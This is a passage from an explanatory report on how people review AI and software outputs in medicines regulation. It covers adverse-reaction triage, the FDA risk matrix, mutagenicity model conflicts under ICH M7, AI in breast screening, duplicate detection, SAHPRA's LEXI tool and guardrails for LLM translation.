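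The classifier's scores may not help either, because it learned to score from past reports. The first reports of a new kind of harm can look like familiar minor complaints, and the classifier may then misclassify them with high confidence. The Swedish study left reports about COVID-19 vaccines out of its prospective test. These reports had increased rapidly from early 2021, with a very different balance of serious and non-serious cases. Leaving them out made the test cleaner, but the results don't cover the kind of sudden change that an agency most needs to prepare for.

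An agency can have a person review certain cases whatever score the system gives them, such as reports of deaths, reactions in newborn babies, or medicines that have just come onto the market. This protects patients only from dangers that someone thought of in advance. To look for other dangers, staff can review a random sample of cases, which may reveal a new problem, though probably not the first case of it.

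If the agency can't tell where a catastrophic error might occur, it may have to review everything. If an error causes a loss of 1,000,000 minutes and affects one report in 10,000, the expected loss is 100 minutes per report. A 10-minute review of every report is then worthwhile if it catches more than a tenth of these errors.

### Delay as an error

Assessors in the Swedish system eventually get to every report, so the harm from a wrong label comes from the delay. Suppose each day that a serious report waits counts as a loss of 50 minutes. If a mislabelled report waits ten extra days, the error counts as a loss of 500 minutes, the value of C used so far.

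Review can also delay a report. If reports wait two days for review, each serious one adds a loss of 100 minutes. The expected loss from review is then 10 + 5 + 100 × e minutes, and the threshold rises from 3% to 3.75%. With an eight-day wait, the threshold is 15%. With a ten-day wait, review is never worthwhile, because a serious report waits as long for the reviewer as it would have with the wrong label.

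An agency that lowers its threshold to be careful can therefore make patients less safe if its reviewers can't keep up. It can avoid this by having reviewers check the reports most likely to be serious first, or by treating those reports as urgent until someone has checked them.

### The FDA's risk matrix

An agency or company often has to plan a system before it has good figures for e and C. It can then use a risk matrix, which replaces the numbers with rough levels. One comes from FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance with seven steps for establishing that an AI model is credible enough for a particular use. The third step is to rate the risk of the model on two scales:

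- **Model influence** is how much the model's output contributes to answering a question, compared with the other evidence.
- **Decision consequence** is how significant the harm would be if the decision were wrong. The FDA recommends considering both how severe the harm is and how probable.

The risk increases with the model's influence on a decision and with the consequence of a wrong decision. In the first of the FDA's two hypothetical examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and trial participants have been spending 24 hours in hospital after each dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to decide which participants are at low risk and can go home. The model would be the only basis for that decision, so its influence is high. A wrongly classified participant could have the reaction at home, so the consequence is also high, which makes the overall risk high.

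In the second example, an AI-based camera system checks whether every vial of an injectable drug contains the right volume. The consequence is again high, because a wrong volume can lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, independently of the AI. The FDA therefore rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

Decision consequence corresponds roughly to C. Human review can reduce the model's influence but not the decision consequence, because the FDA tells companies to rate the consequence regardless of how they use the model. The matrix does not include e. It is used to determine how much evidence a company needs about the model's performance. For a high-risk model, the FDA expects stricter performance criteria and may ask for full details of the model and its data, while for some low-risk models it may ask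 for very little.

The vial example slightly favours the manufacturer. The sample will probably reveal a machine that underfills a whole batch but, like a random sample of reports, it is likely to miss a single bad case. The AI is then the only check on that case. A company that wants a lower rating because a person reviews its software's output should be able to show that this person sees the cases where an error would matter.

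The guidance is for companies and doesn't govern the FDA's own software. It covers AI that companies use to produce evidence for the agency's decisions or to comply with its rules, for example when processing adverse reaction reports. Companies generally keep the documentation for compliance work ready for inspectors rather than submitting it. The guidance doesn't apply to drug discovery, or to uses such as drafting a submission if they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A company's triage software would therefore be covered, but a regulator that wants to use the matrix for its own triage has to adapt it.

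The CIOMS report on pharmacovigilance contains a similar scheme, a model risk matrix. In August 2026, the FDA's device centre proposed a related matrix for medical devices with generative AI. Its two scales are how independently the device acts and what happens if someone relies on a wrong output, according to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz.

The drug guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*. Even when it is final, companies won't have to follow its recommendations. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the FDA's commissioner, its chief AI officer and its acting chief information officer had all left. The acting commissioner said that AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri,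 whom the draft names as a contact, told Bilodeau it was unclear who was now leading the agency-wide work.

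## When a person resolves conflicts

A reviewer may have to resolve a conflict between two models, between a model and a person, or between two records:

- **Two models** give different predictions about the same case, for example about whether a chemical damages DNA.
- **A model and a person** judge the same case differently. For example, a classifier marks an adverse reaction report "serious" and an assessor marks it "not serious".
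- **Two records** seem to describe the same patient but don't match. A doctor may report that a patient recovered from liver failure, while a relative reports that a patient of the same age died of it.

An organisation can also settle conflicts with a fixed rule, as the Swedish agency does when it keeps a report "serious" because the sender marked it so. A rule takes almost no effort to apply, but one that always favours the more worrying answer keeps every false alarm. A reviewer helps if they can tell false alarms from real cases.

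### Double reading and arbitration

The usual way to compare two judgements has four steps:

1. Two readers, human or machine, judge the same case independently. Each records an answer before seeing the other's.
2. Someone, or more often software, compares the answers. The organisation has to define a disagreement in advance. Two assessors who code a reaction as "hepatitis" and "liver injury" disagree about the code, but may agree that the reaction is serious.
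3. If the answers match, the result takes effect.
4. If they differ, the case goes to an arbiter, who looks at both answers and the source material and decides.

The arbiter needs to review only a small share of the cases. The weakness is in step 3, because nobody rechecks a case that both readers got wrong.

Suppose two readers each miss 5% of the serious reports. If their misses are independent, both miss a report 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), and exactly one of them misses it 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). If instead half of each reader's misses are shared, perhaps because both learned from the same old reports, both miss 2.5% of the serious reports, and each misses another 2.5% alone.

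| Truly serious reports | Independent misses | Half of the misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers find it | 90.25% | 92.5% |
| One reader finds it, so it goes to the arbiter | 9.5% | 5% |
| Both readers miss it | 0.25% | 2.5% |

Out of 10,000 serious reports, a perfect arbiter leaves 25 undetected if the misses are independent and 250 if half are shared. An arbiter who gets one case in ten wrong leaves 120 and 300 undetected, respectively. Better arbitration therefore can't do much to reduce shared misses.

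Disagreement rates could easily mislead an agency. The readers with shared misses disagree about half as often, so they look more reliable and create less work, but ten times as many serious reports get past both. To find out how many, someone has to check a random sample of the agreed cases without seeing the readers' answers (a blind audit). The sample has to be large. If one report in ten is serious and the readers raise no false alarms, the 250 shared misses are among about 90,000 reports that both readers marked "not serious", and a sample of 1,000 would contain about three.

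### Two models: impurities that damage DNA

Drug manufacturers use reactive chemicals, and traces of these chemicals or their by-products can remain in the finished medicine. Some of these impurities are mutagenic, meaning they cause DNA mutations that may lead to cancer. The standard laboratory check is the Ames test, which shows whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. To avoid testing every impurity, companies can first predict the result from the chemical's structure.

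The rules for this are in M7, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and industry agree on technical standards. M7 calls for predictions from two kinds of model. A rule-based model uses rules written by experts to detect "structural alerts", which are parts of a molecule known to react with DNA. A statistical model is trained on past test results.

According to EMA's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023), a company needs no further genetic testing if both predictions are negative and patients would take in at most 1 mg of the impurity a day. If a model finds an alert, the company can run an Ames test, which overrides the prediction, or keep the impurity below a limit. EMA's *ICH M7(R2) Guideline on assessment and control of DNA reactive (mutagenic) impurities* (2023) sets this limit at 1.5 micrograms a day, which corresponds to a theoretical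 extra lifetime cancer risk of one in 100,000.

One positive prediction is enough to treat the impurity as potentially mutagenic, so that is the default when models conflict, but an expert can overturn it. *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* (Foster, Fowkes and colleagues, 2020) quotes the guideline, which allows expert knowledge to support or refute "any positive, negative, conflicting or inconclusive prediction", so the expert may also examine predictions on which the models agree. The guideline calls for expert review only "if warranted", but *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions* (2020) describes it as common and highly recommended.

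#### How often the models disagree

Amberg, Andaya and colleagues (2018), in *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results*, compared predictions with Ames results for 15,886 chemicals from companies' private collections. Developers had generally not used these chemicals to build the models. Both models gave a clear answer for 10,083 of them:

| Statistical model | Rule-based model | Chemicals | Mutagenic in the Ames test |
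|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,253 | 59.7% |
| Negative | Positive | 499 | 37.5% |
| Positive | Negative | 353 | 24.7% |
| Negative | Negative | 7,978 | 8.1% |

The models contradicted each other on 852 chemicals, or 8.4%. About a third of these were mutagenic, so an arbiter who always chose the cautious answer would have been wrong about the other two-thirds. Models can disagree more often. Foster and colleagues at the software company Lhasa Limited report that its two models agreed on 70–85% of predictions in several datasets.

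Inconclusive results were more common than contradictions. For about a quarter of all the chemicals in Amberg and colleagues' data, at least one model gave an "out-of-domain" result, meaning that the chemical was too unlike those used to build the model. About 12% of the chemicals had at least one "indeterminate" result, meaning that the model had relevant but conflicting evidence.

An out-of-domain result from one model isn't enough to clear an impurity, and EMA requires additional assessment. However, EMA considers such an impurity unlikely to be mutagenic, because chemists understand well which structures react with DNA. The companies' data only partly support this. When the statistical model was out of domain and the rule-based model was negative, 11.8% of the chemicals were mutagenic, compared with 8.1% when both were negative and about 17% across the whole collection.

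Companies usually ask an expert to assess impurities that fall outside a model's domain. In a review of new drugs approved in 2016 and 2017, which Amberg and colleagues cite, companies used expert knowledge for 70% of these impurities, tested or limited 21%, ran another model for 6% and did nothing further about 3%.

#### How the expert decides

The expert checks which model has evidence about the part of the molecule that matters. In one of Foster and colleagues' examples, the rule-based model flagged a group of atoms that can release formaldehyde, which reacts with DNA. The statistical model predicted that the chemical was harmless, at a confidence level where about 75% of its predictions are right, but none of the chemicals it was trained on contained this group. The reviewers accepted the rule-based model's prediction, and the Ames test was positive.

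In another example, the rule-based model flagged a chemical that metabolism was likely to convert into a type of compound that is often mutagenic. The statistical model's training data included two close relatives of that compound, and both had tested negative. This time the reviewers accepted the statistical model's prediction, and the Ames test was negative.

The company's expert has usually resolved the conflict before the FDA sees it. The agency's reviewer checks the expert's reasoning but doesn't rerun the models. According to Amberg and colleagues, the reviewer can ask an in-house team of computational toxicologists for help, for example if the company's conclusion contradicts a prediction without explanation. In 2016 the team received 217 such requests about M7 submissions, covering 473 chemicals.

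No fixed standard governs these decisions. *Meeting report, ICH M7 relevant workshop* (2018) notes that scientists did not yet agree enough on how experts should judge the models' results. Lhasa Limited has since built a tool that offers reviewers standard arguments for common conflicts, and *Assessing the utility of common arguments used in expert review* concludes that a fairly small number of these arguments can resolve many cases correctly. The tool should make reviewers more consistent, but it could also make them less independent, since the arguments come from the company that makes the models.

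#### How often experts overturn the models

Between May 2016 and April 2017, the FDA's drug centre reviewed predictions for 519 impurities. Amberg and colleagues report that the experts' conclusions matched the models' combined prediction 87% of the time. The experts changed 4.2% of the positive predictions to negative and 2.1% of the negative ones to positive. Of the indeterminate predictions, they changed 61% to negative and 11% to positive, and left 28% unresolved.

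Lhasa Limited's *Is expert review an essential step when assessing mutagenic potential* summarises a later FDA study of 1,002 impurities, in which experts changed 26% of the default predictions. The experts downgraded 24% of the positive predictions, upgraded 4.6% of the negative ones and resolved 91% of the equivocal ones. They often overturned a positive prediction because the mutagenic chemicals it was based on contained another alert that the impurity lacked. The models' confidence scores were a good guide to which predictions the experts would change, so a company could use them to decide where to spend its experts' time.

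These figures count changes whether or not they were correct, and most of the impurities presumably had no Ames result to check the expert against. Foster and colleagues compared expert conclusions with test results, but only for 17 chemicals that workshop organisers had chosen because they were difficult. The models' combined prediction was right for five, wrong for nine and inconclusive for three. After expert review, 11 were right, five were wrong and one was unresolved. The experts still judged two of the eight mutagenic chemicals to be non-mutagenic.

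#### Mutagens that both models miss

The companies' data also allow an estimate of how many misses the two models share. The table above includes about 1,669 mutagenic chemicals. The statistical model missed 50% of them and the rule-based model missed 44%. If these misses were independent, the models would have both missed about 366 mutagens (22%), but they both missed about 646 (39%). Even a perfect arbiter would have caught none of these if shown only the contradictions.

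Some of the 646 may not be real misses. The Ames test doesn't always give the same result when repeated, and Amberg and colleagues point out that 8.1% is in the same range as the test's own reproducibility. But one would also expect the models to share misses, since developers usually build both from public data. A third model built from the same data may not help much as a tie-breaker.

In principle, M7 offers more protection than arbitration alone, because experts can also review negative predictions that agree. A generous estimate is that the experts would have caught between a quarter and just over half of the shared misses (2.1% or 4.6% out of 8.1%). This assumes that the impurities in the FDA's two studies resembled the companies' chemicals and that every upgrade was correct.

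If both predictions miss a mutagenic impurity, a medicine can contain far more of it. Two negative predictions end genetic testing when the daily intake of an impurity is below 1 mg, which is about 670 times the 1.5 micrograms a day allowed for a suspected mutagen, although separate rules for ordinary impurities still apply. The health risk is much harder to estimate. EMA describes the 1.5-microgram limit as very conservative and doesn't assume that exceeding it increases anyone's risk of cancer.

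### A model and a person: breast screening

Medicines regulators don't seem to have published trials in which software and a person judge the same cases and an arbiter settles their disagreements. The best evidence comes from clinical medicine, where many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. If either sees something suspicious, radiologists usually discuss the images and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

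#### AI as an independent second reader

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, tested AI as an additional reader at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and the AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women. Any reader could send a case to the discussion, where radiologists made the final decision. The team could therefore compare several combinations of readers on the same women:

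| Readers | Cancers detected |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 |

The AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had missed. The second radiologist found only eight that both the first radiologist and the AI had missed. So the first radiologist seems to have missed fewer cancers in common with the AI than with the second radiologist, which is a good reason to pair a person with a machine.

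The table includes a cancer only if a reader flagged it and the discussion led to a recall. It therefore leaves out cancers that all three readers missed and cancers that a reader flagged but the radiologists dismissed.

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower and colleagues, 2025), a second analysis of the trial, examined these discussions. The radiologists recalled about 5% of the women whose mammograms only the AI had flagged, and about 14% of those whose mammograms only one radiologist had flagged. Yet among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with about 3% of those flagged only by one radiologist. The radiologists may have been good at separating the AI's few correct flags from its many false alarms. They may also have trusted the AI too little and dismissed some real cancers. Only later diagnoses among the women they didn't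 recall could settle this.

#### AI that directs the readers

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary double reading of their mammograms or to an AI-supported procedure. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk mammograms.

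A radiologist who knows that the software rated a mammogram low-risk may look at it less carefully and miss what the software missed, so this is not independent double reading. The trial therefore had to test the whole procedure, including this effect.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
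| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancers detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening and shows that AI support reduced the number of readings by 44%. The most recent results, from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), cover interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's test for showing that the AI-supported procedure was no more than 20% worse.

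Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, matter here because some were visible at the screening and nobody reported them. Others grew only afterwards. A screening programme eventually learns of most interval cancers through cancer registries. A medicines agency has no comparable source of information, so an adverse reaction report that both the software and an assessor wrongly mark "not serious" usually stays that way.

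MASAI supports replacing one of two human readers in most cases, but not both, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. An agency copying the design could have one assessor read the low-scoring reports and two read the high-scoring ones. Many agencies probably have only one assessor per report already, so they would have no second reading to cut.

### Two records: duplicate reports

A reviewer searching for duplicate reports has to work out from two incomplete accounts whether they describe one patient or two.

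The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which runs the World Health Organization's global database of adverse reaction reports, uses a method called vigiMatch to find likely duplicates. The method gives each pair of reports a score. Matching details raise the score and conflicting ones lower it, and rare matches count for more than common ones. Two reports that share an unusual drug and an exact date of onset therefore score much higher than two that both concern women with nausea.

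Norén, Orre and colleagues (2007) tested the underlying model in *Duplicate detection in adverse drug reaction surveillance*. The model found 63% of the known duplicates, and 71% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates. The Centre has since developed newer models, including a separate one for vaccines. Vaccine reports often resemble each other because many people get the same vaccine at about the same time.

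#### A regulator's automatic system

CIOMS describes a newer system at an unnamed regulator with more than 28 million old reports and about 8,000 new ones a day. Comparing each new report with every old one would take about 224 billion comparisons a day, so the software first discards pairs that have too little in common. It scores the remaining pairs and links those above a threshold into groups. It then chooses the most representative report in each group as the "reference case" and leaves the others out of the statistical search for safety signals.

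In an early study, the algorithm found 77% of the known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports but only 13% among reports on biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms). Of the pairs it flagged, 95% for vaccines and 100% for biologics were true duplicates. The developers have since improved the algorithm, and medical reviewers labelled 2,300 reports to test the finished system, which performed better than the regulator's existing methods.

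Nobody can review all of the system's output. When assessors examine a series of cases in detail, they can look at the duplicate groups and choose a different reference case. CIOMS considers that this eliminates the risks for that kind of analysis. But an assessor might not open a case series until a statistical signal appears, and a wrong merge can prevent that signal. The regulator hasn't yet investigated how removing duplicates affects its signals. When CIOMS described the system, the regulator planned periodic audits but didn't have a solid quality assurance plan.

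#### Uncertain pairs

An agency can set two thresholds instead of one and send the pairs of reports that score between them to a reviewer. Under EMA's 2017 guidance on managing duplicates, a person should confirm suspected duplicates. If the two reports don't contain enough information, the reviewer can ask the senders for more, such as the patient's initials or the hospital's case number. Keeping the reports separate is safer until the senders answer.

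As with serious and minor reports, the right thresholds depend on the consequences of each kind of error. Suppose an agency examines a drug for liver failure once it has three reports. If three patients had liver failure and the software wrongly merges two of their reports, the count stays at two and nobody examines the drug, which could delay a warning. If only two patients had liver failure and the software misses a duplicate, the count reaches three. An assessor then spends some time opening the reports and probably notices that two describe the same person.

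As an invented example, a missed duplicate costs 60 minutes and a wrong merge costs 3,000, averaged over all such errors. A review takes 10 minutes, and for simplicity the reviewer is always right. If p is the probability that two reports describe the same patient, the cheapest options are:

| Option | Expected cost in minutes | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Keep separate, without review | 60 × p | below 17% |
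| Send to a reviewer | 10 | between 17% and 99.7% |
| Merge, without review | 3,000 × (1 − p) | above 99.7% |

If a correct merge saves 60 minutes and a wrong one loses 3,000, an agency without reviewers should merge only pairs that are more than 98% likely to match. Even software that is right about 95% of the pairs it merges can lose more time than it saves. Out of 100 merges, the 95 correct ones save 5,700 minutes and the five wrong ones lose 15,000.

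Reviewing the uncertain pairs may be practical. If 1% of the 8,000 new reports each day had one uncertain match, the 80 reviews would take about 13 hours, or roughly a day's work for two people. The agency could reduce this by concentrating on drugs and reactions with few reports, where a single wrong merge can hide a signal, since one wrong merge among 5,000 reports of nausea hardly matters.

Missed duplicates can also hide real signals. If the database contains many duplicate reports of headaches with a drug, liver failure makes up a smaller share of that drug's reports and stands out less.

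Two reports that clearly describe the same patient may still contain different facts. For example, a doctor may report a recovery before the patient relapses, and the family may later report the death. Choosing the doctor's report as the reference case would then remove a death from the statistics. The reviewer should keep both reports linked, check the dates and ask the doctor what happened.

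## When a person checks compliance

Checking compliance may involve reviewing flags or outputs. In the first task, software searches a document for possible breaches of a rule, and the reviewer decides whether each flagged passage is a breach. In the second, software produces something from a document, such as a translation or a completed form, and the reviewer compares it with the source.

A reviewer who opens only the flagged passages can dismiss false alarms but won't find a gap that the software overlooked, such as the missing kidney data in the diabetes tablet's dossier. Someone checking outputs can miss details that the software left out. Suppose software fills in a database form from a doctor's report of a reaction to the tablet. A reviewer who compares each field with the report will notice if a dose of 5 mg was entered as 50 mg. But if the software left out a rash that the doctor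 mentioned, the form has no entry to compare, and the reviewer will find the rash only by reading the whole report.

| | Checking flags | Checking outputs |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer compares | A flagged passage with a rule | A form, translation or summary with its source |
| Errors that are easy to see | False alarms | Invented or altered facts |
| Errors that stay hidden | Breaches that the software didn't flag | Facts that the software left out, and mistakes in the source |
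| How to look for hidden errors | Check a random sample of unflagged material | Read a random sample of sources before seeing the output |

### A South African tool for generic medicines

The South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA) inherited about 16,000 unfinished applications when it replaced the country's previous regulator in 2018. To clear the generic medicines among them faster, its assessors tried scoring each product's quality risks from 1 (low) to 5 (high) before the assessment, then concentrated on the high-risk areas. The assessment took 68 days or less in the pilot, compared with a median of 272 days for earlier full reviews.

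The scoring itself also takes time. Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence proof-of-concept tool*, describe LEXI, software that does the scoring in four steps:

1. It finds the relevant sections of the dossier by their standard codes.
2. It searches these sections for technical terms and cuts out roughly 100–300 characters of text around each.
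3. For each risk criterion, it retrieves the two passages closest in meaning to the question.
4. Llama 3.1, a fairly small language model that runs on the agency's own computers, rates the criterion and gives an explanation with a reference to the source document.

LEXI also looks up whether European or World Health Organization bodies have already certified the ingredient or product. The assessor gets a summary of the high-risk areas and remains responsible for the decision.

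The model can only rate what the earlier steps find. When the developers tried LEXI on dossiers from Botswana, where companies don't have to follow the international rules for file names, one document appeared under 11 different names across 30 dossiers. The developers had to adapt the software to recognise these names.

#### Test results

In a first test on 53 older dossiers, LEXI rated 80% correctly. The developers revised it and tested it on 30 other dossiers from South Africa and 30 from Botswana. Two South African assessors rated each of their agency's dossiers without seeing LEXI's results, and then settled their differences. The results for both countries together were:

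| | LEXI: high risk | LEXI: low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors: high risk | 31 | 1 | 32 |
| Assessors: low risk | 4 | 24 | 28 |

Danks and colleagues write that LEXI can "process almost 92% of dossiers efficiently", but the 92% is its accuracy (55 of 60). The Botswana result may be slightly inflated, because the developers seem to have adapted the software to the same dossiers they tested it on.

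The claimed time saving is about 91%, from 16 hours per dossier to 1.5 hours. The 16-hour figure for manual work is an estimate, and it is unclear whether the 1.5 hours include the time an assessor needs to check LEXI's ratings.

An assessor might also overlook more than the single missed dossier suggests. LEXI rated 60 dossiers on 15 criteria each, and 28 of the 900 ratings were wrong. In at least ten of those, it gave a low-risk rating to a criterion that the assessors had rated high-risk. Three of these concerned how well the active ingredient dissolves and passes into the body. A dossier can therefore get the right overall rating while one of its risks is missing from the summary. An assessor who uses the summary to decide where to look will then probably give that risk too little attention.

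LEXI doesn't give probabilities, so an agency can't use a review threshold to pick out the doubtful dossiers. It could instead have assessors rate every dossier that LEXI marks low-risk. By the study's figures, rating all 60 dossiers by hand would take 960 hours. Using LEXI for all of them (90 hours) and then rating the 25 low-risk ones by hand (400 hours) would take 490 hours, about half the time, and would have caught the missed dossier.

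Danks and colleagues acknowledge that missing a high-risk dossier matters more than raising a false alarm. The test's pass mark was 90% overall accuracy, which treats both errors alike. They recommend that future tests set a minimum sensitivity.

### Redaction and other flags at the FDA

FDA staff must black out confidential commercial information before releasing documents requested under US freedom of information law. Software now helps them find it. According to the law firm Skadden, FDA officials said at a conference in 2026 that AI-assisted redaction had reached 98% accuracy.

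This figure doesn't show how many of the errors were confidential passages left readable. Suppose the agency wants to release documents with 10,000 passages, of which 300 are confidential. At 98% accuracy, the software makes 200 errors. If it blacked out 200 passages needlessly, nothing confidential is released, but if it missed 200 confidential passages, the agency releases 200 of the 300. It is also unclear whether the officials measured the software alone or the result after a lawyer's review.

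Someone who gets a document with too much blacked out can challenge the redaction, but the agency can't take back a trade secret it has published. A reviewer who checks only the blacked-out passages will find unnecessary redactions but miss the more serious errors, which are secrets left visible. To find those, the reviewer has to read the visible text, which takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save. The agency could limit this reading to documents in which secrets are common, such as descriptions of manufacturing processes.

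Two other FDA uses of AI have a similar weakness. In a pilot announced in May 2026, the agency uses AI to identify low-risk factories for shortened, one-day inspections. An inspector still visits, but has less time to notice that the software was wrong. Officials also acknowledged using AI in connection with warning letters about advertising. A reviewer can check whether an advertisement makes the claim described in a draft letter, but that doesn't reveal misleading advertisements the software missed.

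### Comparing product information with a reference text

Unflagged errors are less of a problem when a document is checked against a fixed text. An agency can compare a company's draft product information with the official template, or a generic medicine's text with that of the original product. Ordinary comparison software marks every character that differs between two files, including harmless differences such as a changed comma.

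A language model can ignore harmless rewording, but it might also treat "take with food" and "take without food" as equivalent. An agency can reduce this risk by using an exact comparison to find the differences and the model only to sort them by importance. If the model can also remove differences from the list, the reviewer is again working from flags that may be incomplete.

The systematic review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* describes narrow checks of this kind as more practical in the near term than software that reasons about drug safety by itself, partly because people can verify the results against a structured standard.

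An example comes from pharmacy practice, not medicines regulation. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* describes a system that breaks a prescription's directions into nine components and compares them with a medication catalogue. If the system extracts "apply" and the catalogue has "take" for the same tablet, it stops without suggesting any directions. The catalogue may contain only some of the nine components for a given drug, so the system can't check the others in this way.

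The reference text can also be wrong. If the original product's leaflet lacks a new warning about kidney function and the generic's leaflet has the same omission, the comparison shows a perfect match.

### Extracting data from adverse reaction reports

Companies receive adverse reaction reports as letters, forms, scanned documents and articles, and staff have to enter the facts in a database. CIOMS describes a company's trial of GPT-4, now an old model, for this work. The company first removed details that could identify the patient. A template then specified which facts the model should extract and where it would probably find them. Other software matched the answers to the permitted values for each field. The reviewer saw the completed form and a copy of the source with the extracted terms highlighted.

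The model extracted an average of 69.4 data points per case, and reviewers corrected 2.4 of them, or 3.5%. The company estimated that the software saved about 20 minutes per case, or 39%, which implies about 51 minutes by hand and 31 with the software. Only four people took part, so some of the difference may come from how fast each of them works.

The 3.5% includes only the errors that reviewers noticed. The company also measured how well the model's answers matched the correct ones. Scores ranged from 85% to 100% for clinical studies, but from 60% to 100% for patient support programmes (schemes that help patients use a medicine). The low scores may come from a few difficult fields or from differences too small to need correction, but reviewers may also have accepted some wrong entries. To find out, the company could have a second person extract the data from a sample of sources without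 seeing the form.

Highlighting makes it quick to confirm an entry, but it also draws attention to the facts the software found. If the software missed a rash, the word "rash" isn't highlighted. A reviewer looking for omissions should therefore read the unhighlighted text.

Another company in the CIOMS report uses AI to translate reports into English, and a human translator checks every translation. This reduced the translation work by about 30% for Portuguese, the first language the company tried. The company monitors quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the wording matches a reference translation. BLEU can't replace the translator, because a translation can reverse the meaning and still share most of its words with the reference, as with "the patient had liver failure" and "the patient had no liver failure".

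### Guardrails

A guardrail is an additional check on what goes into or comes out of an AI system. A hard guardrail gives a yes-or-no answer and can block an output before anyone uses it. A soft guardrail estimates how likely an error is, and the reviewer decides what to do.

Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, tested both types on software that translates Japanese adverse reaction reports into English for the drug company GSK. A journal published the work the following year as *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance* (2025). In the 2024 preprint, experts checked 210 of the translations and found at least one error about a drug name in 59% of them and about a reaction in 66%. The model was small even for its time, so these rates don't show how well current models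 translate. The results for the guardrails are more useful:

| Guardrail | Type | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug names | Hard | Stops a translation if a drug appears in only one of the two texts | Caught every invented drug name in 20 sampled cases, but not every misspelling |
| Unusual documents | Soft | Measures how much a new document differs from past reports | Ranked an unrelated document as more unusual than a real report about 80% of the time |
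| Uncertain words | Soft | Highlights the words about which the model was least certain | Average uncertainty was higher in the more accurate translations |

#### The hard guardrail

The drug-name guardrail looks up the words of the Japanese report and its translation in a dictionary of medicines, which also links brand names to generic ones. If the report mentions only metformin but the translation also mentions insulin, the names don't match, and the case goes to a person or to further software for correction.

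Hakim and colleagues consider an invented drug name a "never event", an error so serious and preventable that it should never happen. They see an advantage in blocking such errors before the reviewer sees them, because a reviewer who corrects a false statement may later remember it as true.

The guardrail missed a misspelled drug name if the translation also contained the correct spelling, which was enough for a match. It would presumably also pass a translation that named the right two drugs but attributed the reaction to the wrong one. The same method worked less well for reaction terms. Many are ordinary words, and the software often failed to match them even between the Japanese reports and the existing human translations. A hard guardrail that blocked so many acceptable translations would return much of the work to people.

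A hard rule can also block correct results. *TSASSISTANT* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the drug company Roche that drafts reports on whether a drug aimed at a particular protein could cause harm. One step finds the equivalent protein in laboratory animals, and a rule discards any candidate whose length differs from the human protein's by more than 20%. In one case the software had started from a wrong, much longer version of the human protein, so the rule discarded the correct animal protein from each of two databases. When the system finds no suitable protein, it lists the databases it searched and its reasons for rejecting each candidate, so an expert can overrule it.

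#### The soft guardrails

Hakim and colleagues tested the document guardrail with 25 texts that weren't genuine reports, including 14 Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. They suggest that a company could use it to flag unusual documents or discard them automatically. The guardrail succeeded in about 80% of these comparisons, so automatic discarding would be risky, because a genuine report of an unusual reaction might be discarded before anyone read it.

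The word guardrail uses entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next words:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of each possible word. If the model gives one word 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.08. If it gives each 50%, the entropy is 1. The software highlights the words with the highest entropy so that the reviewer can check them first.

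Highlighting the words a model is uncertain about only helps if the model is less certain when it is wrong. Hakim and colleagues averaged the entropy over each case and found higher uncertainty in clinically accurate translations than in inaccurate ones. They suggest the model may have been overconfident in the cases it got wrong. The averages don't show whether the highlighted words within a case were more likely to be wrong than the others, which matters more to a reviewer. Until someone has tested this, a reviewer shouldn't treat text without highlights as safe.

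### What makes a check quick

A quicker check lowers the review threshold, so more cases are worth reviewing. In the earlier example, halving the review time from 10 minutes to 5 lowers the threshold from 3% to 2%. But if reviewers also become less careful and leave 2% of results wrong instead of 1%, the threshold goes back to 3%, and the agency saves time but leaves more errors.

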